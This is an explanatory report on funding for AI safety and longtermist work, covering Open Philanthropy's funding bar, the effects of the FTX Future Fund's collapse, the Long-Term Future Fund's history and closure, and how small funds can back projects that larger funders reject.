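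In April 2020, Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI another $7.7 million over two years. With about $1.06 million left from the 2019 grant, this came to $4.38 million a year, which MIRI (2020) estimated at roughly 60% of its predicted budgets for 2020 and 2021.

The share also depends on whether we count all the money given through Open Philanthropy or only the money from its main funders. About $1.46 million of the new grant originally came from Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, who gave through Open Philanthropy. Without his money, the main funders' share was almost exactly 50%. But Open Philanthropy later ended its partnership with Delo, and MIRI reports only that "other funders" replaced his contribution. If Good Ventures made up the difference, its share was about 60%.

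MIRI's predicted budget left about $2.9 million a year for other sources to cover. In the same announcement, MIRI reported $100,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund and $300,000 from another charity, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which had been expected to give twice as much. If a strict 60% limit had determined the size of Open Philanthropy's grant, the missing $300,000 would have lowered the grant by $450,000, and the Long-Term Future Fund's $100,000 would have raised it by $150,000. But Open Philanthropy had already settled on an amount for two years, so a further gift from a small fund would probably not have changed its support until the next renewal.

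## How did the collapse of the FTX Future Fund change the bar for grants?

The FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022, gave away money faster than almost any other funder in its field, and collapsed that November. Its grantees then turned to the remaining funders, which had to become more selective.

### How does a funding bar work?

To spend a fixed budget well, a funder can rank projects by how much good each dollar would do and fund them in order, best first, until the money runs out. The last project it funds sets the funding bar. Funders that support the same field and talk to each other in effect share one list.

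In the example below, five projects each need $200,000. A large funder has $400,000, a new fund has $400,000 and a small fund has $200,000, so every project gets its money until the new fund collapses.

| Project | Value per dollar | Who pays at first | Who pays after the collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | Large funder | Large funder |
| B | 2.5 | New fund | Large funder |
| C | 2.0 | New fund | Small fund |
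| D | 1.5 | Large funder | Nobody |
| E | 1.0 | Small fund | Nobody |

The bar for grants rises from 1.0 to 2.0. Projects B and C lose their funder but find another because they are better than D and E. D and E close, even though they never had a grant from the new fund.

At first, only project E needed the small fund's $200,000. Once the large funder has moved its money to A and B, the other three projects all apply to the small fund. It still has $200,000, enough for one of them, so its bar doubles.

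Real funders can't rearrange their grants this quickly. If the large funder has promised D two years of support, D keeps its money, the small fund funds B, and C closes even though it is better than D. A project can also appear on the list more than once. Open Philanthropy has sometimes ranked the first $1 million of a grant well above the next $1 million, so a higher bar can shrink a grant without ending it.

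### What did the Future Fund pay for?

Most of the FTX Future Fund's money came from Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, according to the fund's *Announcing the Future Fund*. The fund planned to give at least $100 million in its first year, and possibly $1 billion. Fortune (2022) reported that the fund said it had awarded $160 million by 1 September 2022.

A reader of the Effective Altruism Forum counted about $235 million in longtermist grants from Open Philanthropy between July 2021 and the end of 2022. That is about $78 million every six months, roughly half the Future Fund's pace, although the Future Fund's figure includes some grants it had promised but not yet paid.

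In a June 2022 update, the FTX Future Fund (2022) reported 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. Its artificial intelligence (AI) category received only $20 million, compared with $34 million for effective altruism and $30 million for biological risks and recovery from catastrophes. The table divides the total by who found the projects. The AI figures for staff are the total minus the other two rows.

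| Source of the grant | All grants | All money | AI grants | AI money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regrantors | 168 | $31 million | 60 | $11 million |
| Open call for applications | 69 | about $26 million | 15 | $5 million |
| The fund's own staff | 25 | $73 million | 1 | about $4 million |

The FTX Future Fund gave more than 100 regrantors budgets of between $100,000 and a few million dollars, and usually approved their choices within 72 hours. More than 30 of its grants helped individuals develop their skills or change careers. Across all causes, 119 grants were for less than $50,000 and together cost only $2 million.

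Open Philanthropy could easily have afforded another $2 million, but investigating 119 proposals takes a lot of staff time. The LTFF specialized in grants of this size, so it was a natural next place for these applicants to apply.

The Future Fund's team resigned on 10 November 2022. In their letter, they regretted that there were "many committed grants that the Future Fund will be unable to honor" (quoted in Reynolds, 2022, *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried's charity FTX Future Fund have quit*). FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day.

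### Could grantees keep the money they had received?

Grantees also had to worry about *clawbacks*, demands from a bankrupt company's estate for the return of money it paid out before the bankruptcy. Open Philanthropy's managing counsel explained the risk in *Thoughts on legal concerns surrounding the FTX situation* (2022):

- A *preference claim* covers payments from the last 90 days before the bankruptcy, which in this case began around 11 August. The counsel thought the estate would probably ask for some or all of this money back.
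- A *fraudulent conveyance claim* can go back two years. The estate has to argue that the company moved assets away to keep them from its creditors. Such claims are rarer and harder to prove, but the recipient may have done nothing wrong.

The Future Fund was less than nine months old, so the two-year period covered all of its grants. People disagreed about how likely grantees were to lose money. According to one reader's notes from a call with lawyers, the lawyers thought preference claims were "very unlikely" to apply to Future Fund grantees.

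On 19 December, FTX (2022) invited people who had received contributions from the company or its executives to return them. It intended to sue those who didn't and to seek interest. It warned that passing the money on to a charity would not protect the original recipient. In February 2023, FTX (2023) sent confidential letters asking for repayment by the end of the month.

The risk ended for most grantees in November 2024, when the deadline for filing claims passed, according to *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired*. The exceptions were grantees whom the estate had already sued and those who had agreed to extend the deadline. One reader thought grantees outside the United States might also face claims under local laws with longer deadlines.

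Until then, a cautious group had reason to leave Future Fund money unspent. If it set aside $300,000, it needed another $300,000 from elsewhere to carry out the same plans. Clawback risk could therefore raise the bar further by increasing what grantees needed from the remaining funders.

### How did Open Philanthropy set a new bar?

In November 2022, Open Philanthropy paused most new commitments in AI risk, biosecurity and effective altruism community growth while it decided how far to raise its bar for grants, which it expected to take about a month. It still made some urgent grants, especially small ones, that seemed very likely to clear the new bar. It also honored existing commitments and paid for what its core grantees needed to avoid harmful disruption.

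FTX's collapse contributed to the higher bar, but Open Philanthropy would probably have raised its bar anyway. Its available capital had fallen with the stock market, including the price of Meta shares, while the longtermist community and Open Philanthropy's own spending had both grown. In its report on 2023, Open Philanthropy said that its available assets had fallen by half and then recovered half of the loss, to about three quarters of their earlier value.

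Open Philanthropy invited Future Fund grantees affected by the collapse to apply, but it did not promise them funding and planned to judge them by its usual standard. This fits the five-project example, where a project moves up the list only if it is better than the alternatives. To soften the change, one reader of the pause announcement proposed three-month exit grants for staff at projects that no longer met the bar. Another suggested asking the Future Fund's former team which of their grants they were most enthusiastic about, since the team had already done much of the work of assessing them.

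The pause ended around December. In January 2023, Open Philanthropy explained how it had chosen the new bar:

1. It ranked nearly all its longtermist grants from the previous 18 months, together with some from FTX-associated funders. Of any two grants, the one it would make if it could make only one ranked higher.
2. It estimated how much it could spend each year if its longtermist money had to last 20 to 50 years. With a real return of 5%, it could spend about 8% of its starting capital each year for 20 years, or 5.5% for 50 years.
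3. It divided the ranked list into tiers and considered what it would cost to fund everything down to each tier.
4. It decided to fund everything in tier 4 or better, and tier 5 under some conditions, such as when a grant took little time to investigate.

About 40% of Open Philanthropy's longtermist grants from those 18 months, by value, fell in tier 4 or better, and about 70% fell in tier 5 or better. Open Philanthropy considered 55% a reasonable single estimate of the share that would clear the new bar. Using the reader's total of $235 million, about $106 million of those grants would not have cleared it.

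Open Philanthropy expected its longtermist giving to stay level or grow in the coming years, because so many good projects now lacked other funding. It planned to choose from a longer list of projects.

We can't tell from the 55% figure how much more good a marginal grant did under the new bar. Excluding the worst 45% of past grants would hardly change the value of the marginal grant if the grants ranged in value only from 1.0 to 1.2 per dollar, but it would change it a lot if they ranged from 1 to 10. When a reader asked whether the marginal grant was now two or three times as good, Open Philanthropy said it had no good answer. It had ranked the grants because it found their actual values too hard to estimate.

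For the same reason, it based the bar on a sustainable budget. In theory, it would have preferred to estimate the value of every current and future grant, then make any grant better than the worst one it would otherwise ever make. It had tried making such estimates, but did not trust the resulting recommendations enough to follow them.

Some readers thought that planning for 20 to 50 years was too slow if AI might transform the world much sooner. A 10-year plan would have let Open Philanthropy spend about 13% of its starting capital each year and therefore set a lower bar. Open Philanthropy replied that it might want extra money shortly before such a change, when it would be clearer what to do. It had also looked at the projects below the bar and did not think they were good enough to justify spending faster.

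Readers also asked Open Philanthropy to publish the ranking so that other funders could see what it was likely to turn down. Others worried that people would treat one grant's tier as a judgment on the whole organization. Without a public list, a small fund had to work out which of its new applicants had narrowly missed Open Philanthropy's bar.

### Which projects could the LTFF no longer support?

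The LTFF's bar is easier to follow because the fund published it as a score. A fund manager rated each application from −5 to +5, and other managers could add their own ratings. The fund approved the grant if the average was above a threshold, which was 2.0 before November 2022, 2.5 from then until July 2023, and 2.9 by August 2023.

In August 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund described what it might support at different levels of fundraising over the next six months. Its managers ranked the previous six months' applications by score, added up their costs, and blended details from real applications into fictional examples. Each row below gives one project that the fund would probably support only if it raised at least the amount shown.

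| Raised over six months | Matching threshold | Example of an additional grant |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | Far above 2.9 | $40,000 for a four-month fellowship for a vital senior contractor at a leading AI safety institution |
| $1 million | Above 2.9 | $120,000 for a researcher with a machine learning PhD to develop a new way of interpreting AI models |
| $5 million | 2.5 | $75,000 for a gifted recent master's graduate to work with a senior researcher on safety evaluations |
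| $7.5 million | 2.0 | $85,000 for a computer science PhD graduate to try a new area, after an earlier grant had produced no substantial results |
| $10 million | Below 2.0 | $2,000 for a PhD student to present a paper that the managers did not consider particularly impactful |

At a threshold of 2.9, the LTFF could fund the kinds of project in the first two rows but only some of those in the $5 million row. If it raised $1.2 million, for example, it would have about $200,000 for that third group.

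The change particularly affected people at the start of their careers. A typical borderline applicant was a recent graduate of a leading university who wanted 6 to 12 months of funding for a research project. A mentor might be excited about the project, but the fund's managers were not. Linch Zhang, a fund manager, thought the median application of this kind would score a little below 2.5 but just above 2.0, which was enough to be funded before November 2022 but not afterward.

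When managers gave these scores, they mainly tried to judge whether an application was above the threshold, and they scored obvious successes and failures less precisely. The scores don't measure value per dollar, so a project that scored 2.9 is not necessarily 45% better than one that scored 2.0.

In 2023 the LTFF had unusually many good applications, as we would expect from the five-project example, and unusually few donations. EA Funds (2023), which ran the LTFF, thought much of the fall in donations was due to the FTX crash, which had left other longtermist organizations short of money too. EA Funds also blamed the poor performance of technology shares and cryptocurrency.

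But many of the applicants would have applied even without the collapse. Oliver Habryka, who also managed grants for the LTFF, cited participants in MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers, who wanted to continue projects they had started there. Lawrence Chan, another manager, wanted to fund between a third and half of the AI safety applications he had reviewed, far more than the budget allowed. Because the field was training more researchers, the LTFF needed more money just to keep its bar for grants the same.

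The LTFF spread donations over several months but generally did not save them for later years, so a fall in donations soon raised its bar for grants. Open Philanthropy planned over decades and could draw on its capital in a bad year.

By September 2023, new donations and money from Open Philanthropy had eased the Long-Term Future Fund's shortage, but the fund still turned down projects it found promising. *The Grant Decision Boundary*, a list the fund published later, includes a six-month stipend for independent AI safety research among its borderline cases.

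### Where is the bar now?

Open Philanthropy kept its higher bar after another internal review, even though its assets had partly recovered. A project good enough to clear the bar still had to wait for someone to assess it, and the organization was slow to expand its technical safety grants.

Coefficient Giving more than tripled its funding for technical AI safety in 2025. It said that more capable AI had made experimental safety research easier, and that the field now lacked money and talent more than useful ideas. It published a detailed call for proposals and changed its approval process so staff could act faster.

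Coefficient has not published a figure for its current bar. In its March 2026 letter, it said that nearly all its funds had larger budgets that year, but the money still fell well short of the available opportunities. A larger budget lowers the bar only if the list of good projects grows more slowly than the budget. In the five-project example, the remaining funders have $600,000 after the collapse, and the bar is 2.0. If their budgets double but three new projects appear that are as good as A, B and C, the bar stays at 2.0.

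The bar for technical safety grants is probably lower than in 2023, because Coefficient's spending has grown so much. But grantmakers' time is still scarce, so some projects well above the bar may not have a grant. Budgets can also change quickly. In March 2026 Coefficient warned that its AI giving might not increase dramatically that year, yet by September it was on track to nearly triple its 2025 total for AI safety.

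### Why does the value of a small grant depend on the year?

Take a project worth 1.5 per dollar. If it clears the large funder's bar and the large funder's staff have time to assess it, assume that the large funder would pay for all of it, so a small fund's grant is fully offset. Otherwise the large funder gives nothing. The formula from the earlier section then gives these values:

| Situation | Large funder's bar | Offset rate | Value of the small fund's dollar |
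|---|---|---|---|
| Money is plentiful | 1.0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Another major funder has just collapsed | 2.0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Budgets have recovered, but staff have no time for the project | 1.2 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Budgets have recovered, and staff have time | 1.2 | 1 | 1.2 |

The same grant does 50% more good just after the collapse than when money is plentiful. The small fund could do even better after the collapse by funding a project worth just under 2.0, because the large funder would turn that down too.

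The effect of a grant also depends on the project's stage. Coefficient gave $250,000 in 2019 to the student side project that became MATS. It had no permanent full-time staff at first, and its first group had five fellows, compared with around 100 in recent groups. The same sum would make much less difference to MATS today. But Coefficient picked this example knowing how well it had turned out, and it described its early AI grants as highly speculative.

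A fund that can move money between years should spend more when the bar is high. A commenter on the 2022 pause argued that if Open Philanthropy could predict that its bar would later fall, it should lower the bar immediately, because money does more good when funding is scarce. That was hard to do in 2022 because nobody knew whether Meta's share price would recover or who the next large donor would be.

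## Did the Long-Term Future Fund become independent of Open Philanthropy?

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) became only partly independent of Open Philanthropy. In 2023 Open Philanthropy stopped guaranteeing the LTFF a fixed amount, and the Open Philanthropy employee who chaired the fund arranged to step down. But the temporary match that replaced the guarantee made the LTFF rely more on Open Philanthropy for several months, and the fund gave away much less afterwards.

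### What tied the fund to Open Philanthropy?

In mid-2023 the LTFF was one of four funds at EA Funds, a project of the charity Effective Ventures. Caleb Parikh led EA Funds and was its only full-time employee. Open Philanthropy paid all of EA Funds' operating costs, about $700,000 a year. It also gave money that the LTFF and another of the four funds, the EA Infrastructure Fund, passed on as grants.

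The two organizations also shared people. Asya Bergal became chair of the LTFF in February 2021 and joined Open Philanthropy that April. Max Daniel, who chaired the Infrastructure Fund, joined Open Philanthropy in November 2022. Their supervisor there, Claire Zabel, sat on the board of Effective Ventures and met regularly with Parikh to hear updates and give advice.

Most of the LTFF's money came from donors other than Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy put few restrictions on its grants to the fund, and only a few of its employees knew much about what the fund was doing.

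The fund's managers sometimes deferred to Open Philanthropy without being asked. Parikh had spoken with several who wanted to give its views more weight than either he or Open Philanthropy's grantmaker for EA Funds thought necessary. In a comment on Bergal's *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (2023), a former manager wrote that managers were more likely to rely on Open Philanthropy's opinion of a new organization with a large budget because they worked part-time and such organizations take a long time to assess.

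### Where did the LTFF's money come from?

The published figures are patchy and cover periods that don't line up with one another. The 2025 figure is Manifund's estimate.

| Period | Grants made | Known income | Open Philanthropy's share of that income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $1.3 million | Unknown | Unknown |
| 2022 | $12 million | $7.4 million | 40–45% |
| May 2023 to March 2024 | $5.4 million | At least $5.25 million, from the match and the gifts that earned it | Two thirds |
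| 2025 | $1.2 million | Unknown | Unknown |

EA Funds' August 2023 appeal to donors put Open Philanthropy's share of the LTFF's 2022 funding at 40%, but the LTFF's grant report, *April 2023* (EA Funds, 2023), put it at about 45%. If these percentages apply to the $7.4 million, Open Philanthropy gave between $3.0 million and $3.3 million. The Infrastructure Fund depended on Open Philanthropy much more, for 84% of its funding.

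The LTFF paid out far more in 2022 than it received, so it must have used savings. By 3 July 2023 it had $992,870 left, enough for about one month of spending. Open Philanthropy supplied less than half of the fund's income, but the fund could not have gone long without that money. The other donors would have had to give 67% more to replace a 40% share, or 82% more to replace a 45% share.

### What changed in August 2023?

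Open Philanthropy's staff had proposed the separation earlier that year. Parikh said both sides had become more eager for a visibly independent fund since the FTX Future Fund shut down. Open Philanthropy also wanted to reduce the risk that one organization's actions would damage the other's reputation.

Daniel was to step down as chair of the Infrastructure Fund on 2 August, and Bergal planned to leave her post in October. EA Funds said it was unlikely to let anyone chair one of its funds while working at Open Philanthropy, although ordinary fund managers could still work there. Parikh would report to a different member of the Effective Ventures board.

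Open Philanthropy also replaced its fixed grants with a match. For six months it would give $2 for every $1 the public gave to either fund, up to $3.5 million per fund. It would not match gifts from any donor who gave the two funds more than $5 million a year, or who seemed to give more than $20 million a year to the wider field. Zabel said that matching such donors could make the funds more dependent on existing major donors, when the aim was to find new ones.

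Parikh hoped that the separation would:

- bring more diverse views into grantmaking
- make small and medium-sized projects less reliant on one funder
- make people more willing to disagree with Open Philanthropy
- let EA Funds support work that it valued more than Open Philanthropy did.

He did not intend to pick grants just because Open Philanthropy would disagree with them. When a reader asked how he would ensure a wider range of views, he said he would consider this when hiring, but was mostly looking for good judgment and grantmaking skills. EA Funds did not expect its outlook to change much, but expected to share fewer of Open Philanthropy's mistakes.

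Zabel wanted the match to increase the influence of outsiders who had examined the funds and thought them worth supporting. Under a match, those donors decide how much the large funder gives, which GiveWell in 2015 had considered the main drawback of matching.

One reader of the appeal suspected that Open Philanthropy was withdrawing its support. It had recently raised its bar for longtermist grants, and the reader thought that the LTFF might no longer meet it and that the match might be a generous last payment. Zabel's explanation doesn't rule this out. She said that Open Philanthropy had often thought the funds' past grants seemed valuable, but that donors should not read the match as a strong endorsement. Open Philanthropy did not promise to match donations after six months, and any later match might be at a lower rate.

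### How large was the funding gap?

The LTFF believed it could spend $1 million a month on projects above its funding bar. It expected about $120,000 a month from donors, which the match would turn into $360,000. That left $640,000 a month unfunded, or $3.84 million over six months.

EA Funds first calculated that another $1.27 million from donors would close this gap. Together with the $720,000 it already expected, that would have required almost $4 million from Open Philanthropy, above the $3.5 million limit. In its appeal later in August, EA Funds accounted for the limit, added $200,000 for operating costs, and set a target of $6.2 million, with $3.5 million from Open Philanthropy and $2.7 million from everyone else. If the appeal had raised exactly that, Open Philanthropy would have supplied 56% of the money, a larger share than in 2022.

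By 13 September, donors had given or firmly promised $1.1 million. With the match, this came to $3.3 million, enough to spend about $550,000 a month. By 21 December, donors had given the $1.75 million needed to claim the whole match. The Infrastructure Fund's match was still well short of its limit, and EA Funds expected it to stay below it until the offer ended in late January.

### How much of this money was additional?

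EA Funds warned that under the old arrangement, an extra $1 from a donor could lead Open Philanthropy to give $1 less, an offset rate as high as 1. Under the match, an extra $1 led Open Philanthropy to give $2 more, an offset rate of −2, at least until the matching money ran out.

Zhang, a fund manager, was reasonably confident that Open Philanthropy would not have given the LTFF the matching money without the donations. But he cautioned donors that although the match tripled their gifts, it did not triple the good they did, because Open Philanthropy would otherwise have spent the money on other longtermist grants. Zabel confirmed that this was the likely alternative.

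Under the earlier formula, each donated dollar was worth 3*v* − 2*w*, where *v* is the value of a dollar at the LTFF and *w* is its value in Open Philanthropy's marginal grant. A member of the EA Funds team worked through two cases with *v* set to 1. If Open Philanthropy's marginal grant does 90% as much good per dollar as the LTFF, a matched dollar does 1.2 times as much good as an unmatched one. If it does only 10% as much, the multiple is 2.8. Someone who thought the two were equally good had no reason to care about the match, which was most valuable to people who thought the LTFF chose much better grants than Open Philanthropy did.

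The limit also affects a gift's offset rate. Suppose donors gave $2 million before the deadline, $250,000 more than they needed to claim the full match. If a donor who gave $1,000 in September had given nothing, Open Philanthropy would have matched $1,000 from a later donor instead. It would have paid $3.5 million either way, so the September gift brought in no matching money and its offset rate was 0. The same would have been true of every small donor, even though together they brought in the whole $3.5 million. Nobody could have known in September that donors would reach the limit with weeks to spare.

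An early gift arrived when the LTFF had little in reserve. Parikh guessed that $100 in August or September was about as useful to the fund as $140 three months later, though he said this was mostly a gut impression.

It is also unclear whether the match gave the LTFF more than Open Philanthropy would have given under the old arrangement. The $3.5 million was only slightly more than Open Philanthropy's estimated contribution in 2022. If Open Philanthropy would otherwise have made another fixed grant of about $3 million, most of the matching money replaced that grant. Zhang's claim is instead about what would have happened if donors had given nothing after the match began.

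The donors' own $1.75 million was not all additional either. EA Funds had expected $720,000 over six months without a special appeal, so the appeal and the match may have brought in about $1 million more. Zhang thought some regular donors had given earlier than usual. Other gifts came from money already set aside for similar work. Evan Hubinger, a former LTFF manager and a regrantor on Manifund, kept some of his budget for exceptional opportunities and gave the rest to the LTFF. He admitted that this somewhat defeated the purpose of having independent regrantors, but thought the LTFF's shortage of money justified it.

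### What happened in 2024 and 2025?

Zhang, Parikh and colleagues (2024), in *May 2023 to March 2024*, reported that the LTFF paid out $5.4 million in 11 months, or about $490,000 a month, roughly half of what the fund thought it could spend well. The fund approved 19% of applications, down from 30% in the year to March 2023, when its bar was lower.

The fund had trouble finding managers as well as money. Managers typically worked 3 to 10 hours a week on top of other jobs, and Bergal thought this arrangement was inadequate for the number of applications. The median response time from January 2022 to April 2023 was 29 days. Bergal suggested hiring a full-time chair, and EA Funds advertised for one in October 2023. By spring 2024 the chair was Parikh, who already ran EA Funds.

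In December 2023 the LTFF's team also launched the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, for people who wanted to support AI safety without endorsing longtermism. Some of these donors might otherwise have given to the LTFF, so the LTFF's figures could understate how much money the team attracted.

By late 2024 the LTFF had spent the matched money, and Zhang said the fund was still turning down many applications it expected to be very valuable. *A qualitative case for LTFF filling critical ecosystem gaps* estimated that the fund needed well over $1 million a year to do its job, since $1 million pays for only about ten person-years of work. Manifund's estimate of $1.2 million in grants for 2025 is close to that minimum.

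Changes at the fund's host also slowed its work. Effective Ventures was closing down, so EA Funds had to leave. Parikh and two leaders of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) announced in *EA Funds and CEA are merging* that the two projects would become one organization, with a target date of 1 July 2025. Because of the move, EA Funds stopped processing new grants during June and July. According to *EA Funds' Grantmaking Pause runs 1 June* (2025), anyone who applied after 9 May had to wait until at least 1 August, which could be too late for people choosing between an independent research project and a job.

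### Why did the managers close the fund?

Parikh announced the closure in August 2026. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, he gave his own reasons and said other managers might not share all of them.

Parikh and his colleagues had other work that seemed more valuable. Oliver Habryka, for example, had just started Lightcone Commons, a platform where several funders give through a joint round. Parikh also doubted that making grants full-time would make him better at it. He thought that people who spend most of their time on research or running organizations are better at spotting promising ideas that others have overlooked. The LTFF had relied on such people from the start, which is one reason it never had much staff time.

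Parikh also disliked the limits of being part of CEA. Some of the grants he was most excited about went to individuals or for-profit companies, or supported work close to policy and advocacy. These grants took extra legal work and could risk CEA's reputation. Over time he found himself considering only grants that CEA could easily handle. He thought CEA's caution was reasonable but didn't want to work under it.

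The LTFF was also less needed than in 2017, when few others made grants in AI safety. Several funders now had large programs for technical research, policy and people changing careers. In 2023, Bergal had suggested that other funders might take over the LTFF's role and said she would be happy if they did.

Parikh did not cite a lack of money. The fund had about $3.7 million left, roughly three times what Manifund estimates it gave away in 2025. By the end, its managers' time and its host's constraints seem to have limited its grants more than a shortage of donations did, unlike in 2023.

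The managers decided to spend about three quarters of the balance, or $2.8 million, on existing LTFF applications and other longtermist projects. Most of it would go through the first Lightcone Commons round, which Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn also funded. To avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest, Lightcone waived its usual 5% fee on the LTFF's money, which would have been up to $140,000. A reader pointed out that a more important conflict remained, because the field is so small that the people choosing grants would inevitably be assessing friends and former colleagues.

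### What replaced it?

The remaining $0.9 million went toward a new fund at CEA, the Transformative AI Fund. That is enough for roughly 21 grants at the LTFF's lifetime average of about $43,000 per grant. Manifund expects the two funds to give a combined $4 million in 2026, and the LTFF's old balance could cover nearly all of it.

The new fund supports similar work to the LTFF. EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* describes typical grants of $10,000 to $150,000 for people and organizations starting something new, with applications open all year. The new fund's scope is narrower, since the LTFF could fund any longtermist project, although most of the LTFF's recent grants were for AI.

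The new fund differs from the LTFF mainly in how it makes decisions. Its head, Lowe Lundin, who previously led AI grantmaking at the Astralis Foundation, works on it full-time and is building a full-time team. This should help with the slow replies that Bergal described, but Parikh thought this model was less likely to produce deep expertise. Parikh, who advises the new fund, decided against passing on the LTFF's name because its reputation depended on the judgment of particular people, and he wanted donors to judge Lundin's team on its own record.

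Little of that record exists yet. The fund plans to publish its first quarterly report before the end of 2026, with figures on its grants and response times. Giving What We Can, which advises donors, lists the fund but has not evaluated it.

### Which kinds of dependence ended?

The clearest change was in staff. The managers who wrote the 2024 grant report with Parikh included Habryka, who ran Lightcone Infrastructure, and Lawrence Chan, who had joined from an AI safety research group. Zhang had been a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities. Applicants who had publicly criticized Open Philanthropy no longer had to apply to a fund chaired by an Open Philanthropy employee.

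The financial tie is harder to judge. The guaranteed grants and the match both ended, but at some point after May 2023, Open Philanthropy recommended two more grants to EA Funds, totaling just over $5 million. The total is large enough to include the LTFF's full $3.5 million match, and some of it was for operating expenses, so Open Philanthropy was still paying at least part of the cost of running the fund. We don't know what share of the LTFF's income came from Open Philanthropy in 2024 and 2025 because we don't have a breakdown for those years.

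Even if the LTFF received nothing from Open Philanthropy in 2025, it had become independent mainly by shrinking, rather than by replacing Open Philanthropy's money. In 2022, the LTFF gave $12 million, and Open Philanthropy supplied 40–45% of its income. Other donors supplied more than $4 million of that income, over three times what the LTFF gave away in 2025. This did little to help small projects that wanted an alternative to Open Philanthropy, because the LTFF had much less money to give them.

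The fund still depended on a host organization, perhaps more than before. Effective Ventures had an Open Philanthropy employee on its board in 2023. CEA, which took over as host, received a grant of about $9 million the year before the merger, on Open Philanthropy's recommendation (Open Philanthropy 2024). Parikh attributed CEA's limits to legal and reputational risks, and there is no sign that Open Philanthropy imposed them. But the LTFF was supposed to be free to back unusual projects, and its host's caution discouraged some of them. The Transformative AI Fund's scope includes the same kinds of grant, and CEA is trying to make them easier to approve.

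Nobody has measured whether the LTFF's judgments became more independent. A useful test would compare the LTFF's decisions before and after August 2023 on applicants that Open Philanthropy had also assessed. If the LTFF's managers had stopped deferring to Open Philanthropy, the two funders should have disagreed more often after that date.

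## Can small funds rescue good work that the largest funder rejects?

If the largest funder won't pay for a project, it has no grant to cut when a small fund contributes. The offset rate is then close to zero, and the small fund's grant adds nearly its full amount to the project, which is the argument for small funds acting as a backstop.

The offset rate may not be exactly zero, because the large funder could change its mind next year or another small fund could have paid for the project anyway. For example, if SFF would have supported a group that AISTOF rescues, AISTOF's grant saves SFF money, so the offset comes from SFF rather than the large funder.

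A bigger worry is that the large funder may have rejected the project because it isn't very good. The large funder often has more staff and advisers, and a fund that looks mainly at rejected projects could be choosing from the weakest part of the field.

### How much should a rejection count?

Suppose 1,000 projects apply to both a large funder and a small fund. 400 are strong and do 2 units of good per dollar, and 600 are weak and do 0.5. The large funder's marginal grant does 1 unit of good per dollar. The small fund misjudges 30% of each kind, so it likes 280 of the strong projects and 180 of the weak ones. The large funder misjudges 20% of each kind.

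The table shows what the small fund can expect from projects that it likes and the large funder rejects.

| Why the large funder rejects | Strong projects | Weak projects | Share that are strong | Value per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All are outside its scope | 280 | 180 | 61% | 1.41 |
| Half are outside its scope, and it judges the rest on merit | 168 | 162 | 51% | 1.26 |
| It judges all on merit, and the funders' mistakes are independent | 56 | 144 | 28% | 0.92 |
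| It judges all on merit, and the funders often make the same mistakes | 16 | 84 | 16% | 0.74 |

In the third row, the large funder wrongly rejects 20% of the 280 strong projects and correctly rejects 80% of the 180 weak ones. The small fund's dollar is worth 0.92 on average, so the small fund would do slightly more good by supporting a project where the large funder offsets the small fund's whole grant.

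If mistakes are independent, both funders misjudge the same project 6% of the time (30% × 20%). In the last row, this rises to 16%. The large funder alone then misjudges only 4% of strong projects, which leaves 16 for the small fund to rescue. The small fund alone still misjudges 14% of weak projects, or 84 of them, so most disagreements are the small fund's mistakes.

A specialist fund that is more accurate than the large funder has better odds of picking strong projects from the rejected ones. If it misjudges only 10% of projects and its mistakes are independent of the large funder's, 60% of the rejected projects it likes are strong. That share rises to 70% if both funders misjudge the same 6% of projects. If the two funders are equally accurate, the share is 40% however much their mistakes overlap, but more overlap leaves fewer strong projects for the small fund to find.

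Nobody has measured this overlap in AI safety. It is probably substantial, because the funders know the same people, often ask the same advisers, and share staff and evaluators. Schmidt Sciences' *JueYan Zhang*, for example, lists AISTOF's manager as a grantor for SFF too.

### What if the project could do harm?

A weak research project wastes money, but a badly run lobbying campaign could turn politicians against AI safety. When a project could be harmful in this way, having many independent funders creates a problem called the *unilateralist's curse*. The project needs only one funder to go ahead, so the most optimistic funder decides, even if all the others correctly see the danger.

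Suppose each of five funders has an independent 10% chance of mistaking a harmful project for a good one. The chance that at least one pays for it is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. If they agree to fund a project only when at least two favor it, the chance falls to about 8%. This rule also blocks some good projects, so it makes sense only where the possible harm is serious.

A small fund that backs rejected projects is especially exposed to the curse because it acts after others have said no. One critic on LessWrong accused Open Philanthropy of trying to block or restrain several efforts to explain AI risks to policymakers. As the critic understood it, Open Philanthropy considered the people involved too inexperienced and the risks too high. The critic thought Open Philanthropy had usually made the wrong choice, but accepted that it might have prevented harm in some cases. A small fund considering such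 a project should find out what the large funder was afraid of before deciding that it was too cautious.

### Which rejections say little about quality?

The right response depends on the large funder's reason:

| Reason for rejection | What it suggests about the project | What the small fund should find out |
|---|---|---|
| Below the funding bar | It is probably worse than the funder's marginal grant | What the large funder could have misjudged |
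| Outside the funder's scope | Very little | Whether the scope is likely to change |
| Reputational risk | Little about the benefits | Whether the project could also damage other groups |
| Too small to process | Very little | Whether it can assess the project cheaply |
| No staff time | Very little | Whether the large funder will have time soon |

The large funder's bar can move, as it did in 2022–2023, so a project that narrowly missed it may be nearly as good as the funder's marginal grant. A lack of staff time can also be temporary. If the large funder would have paid for a one-off study a year later, a small fund's grant makes the results available a year sooner, but the offset rate over both years is 1.

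In practice, the reasons for rejection overlap, and applicants may not learn which ones applied. Habryka claimed that Open Philanthropy could say little about what it was unable to fund because it worried that an explanation would make people annoyed with Moskovitz. A small fund that doesn't know the reason is at best in the position described in the table's second row.

### What did Good Ventures stop funding in 2024?

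In 2024 Good Ventures announced that it was leaving "a handful of sub-causes" and would not, by default, enter new causes in the near term. The sub-causes it left made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking and less than 10% of any one focus area. It said its leaders didn't have enough time and energy for so many causes. It also said the decision did not reflect the value of the grantees' work, and that it was very likely leaving good opportunities for other donors.

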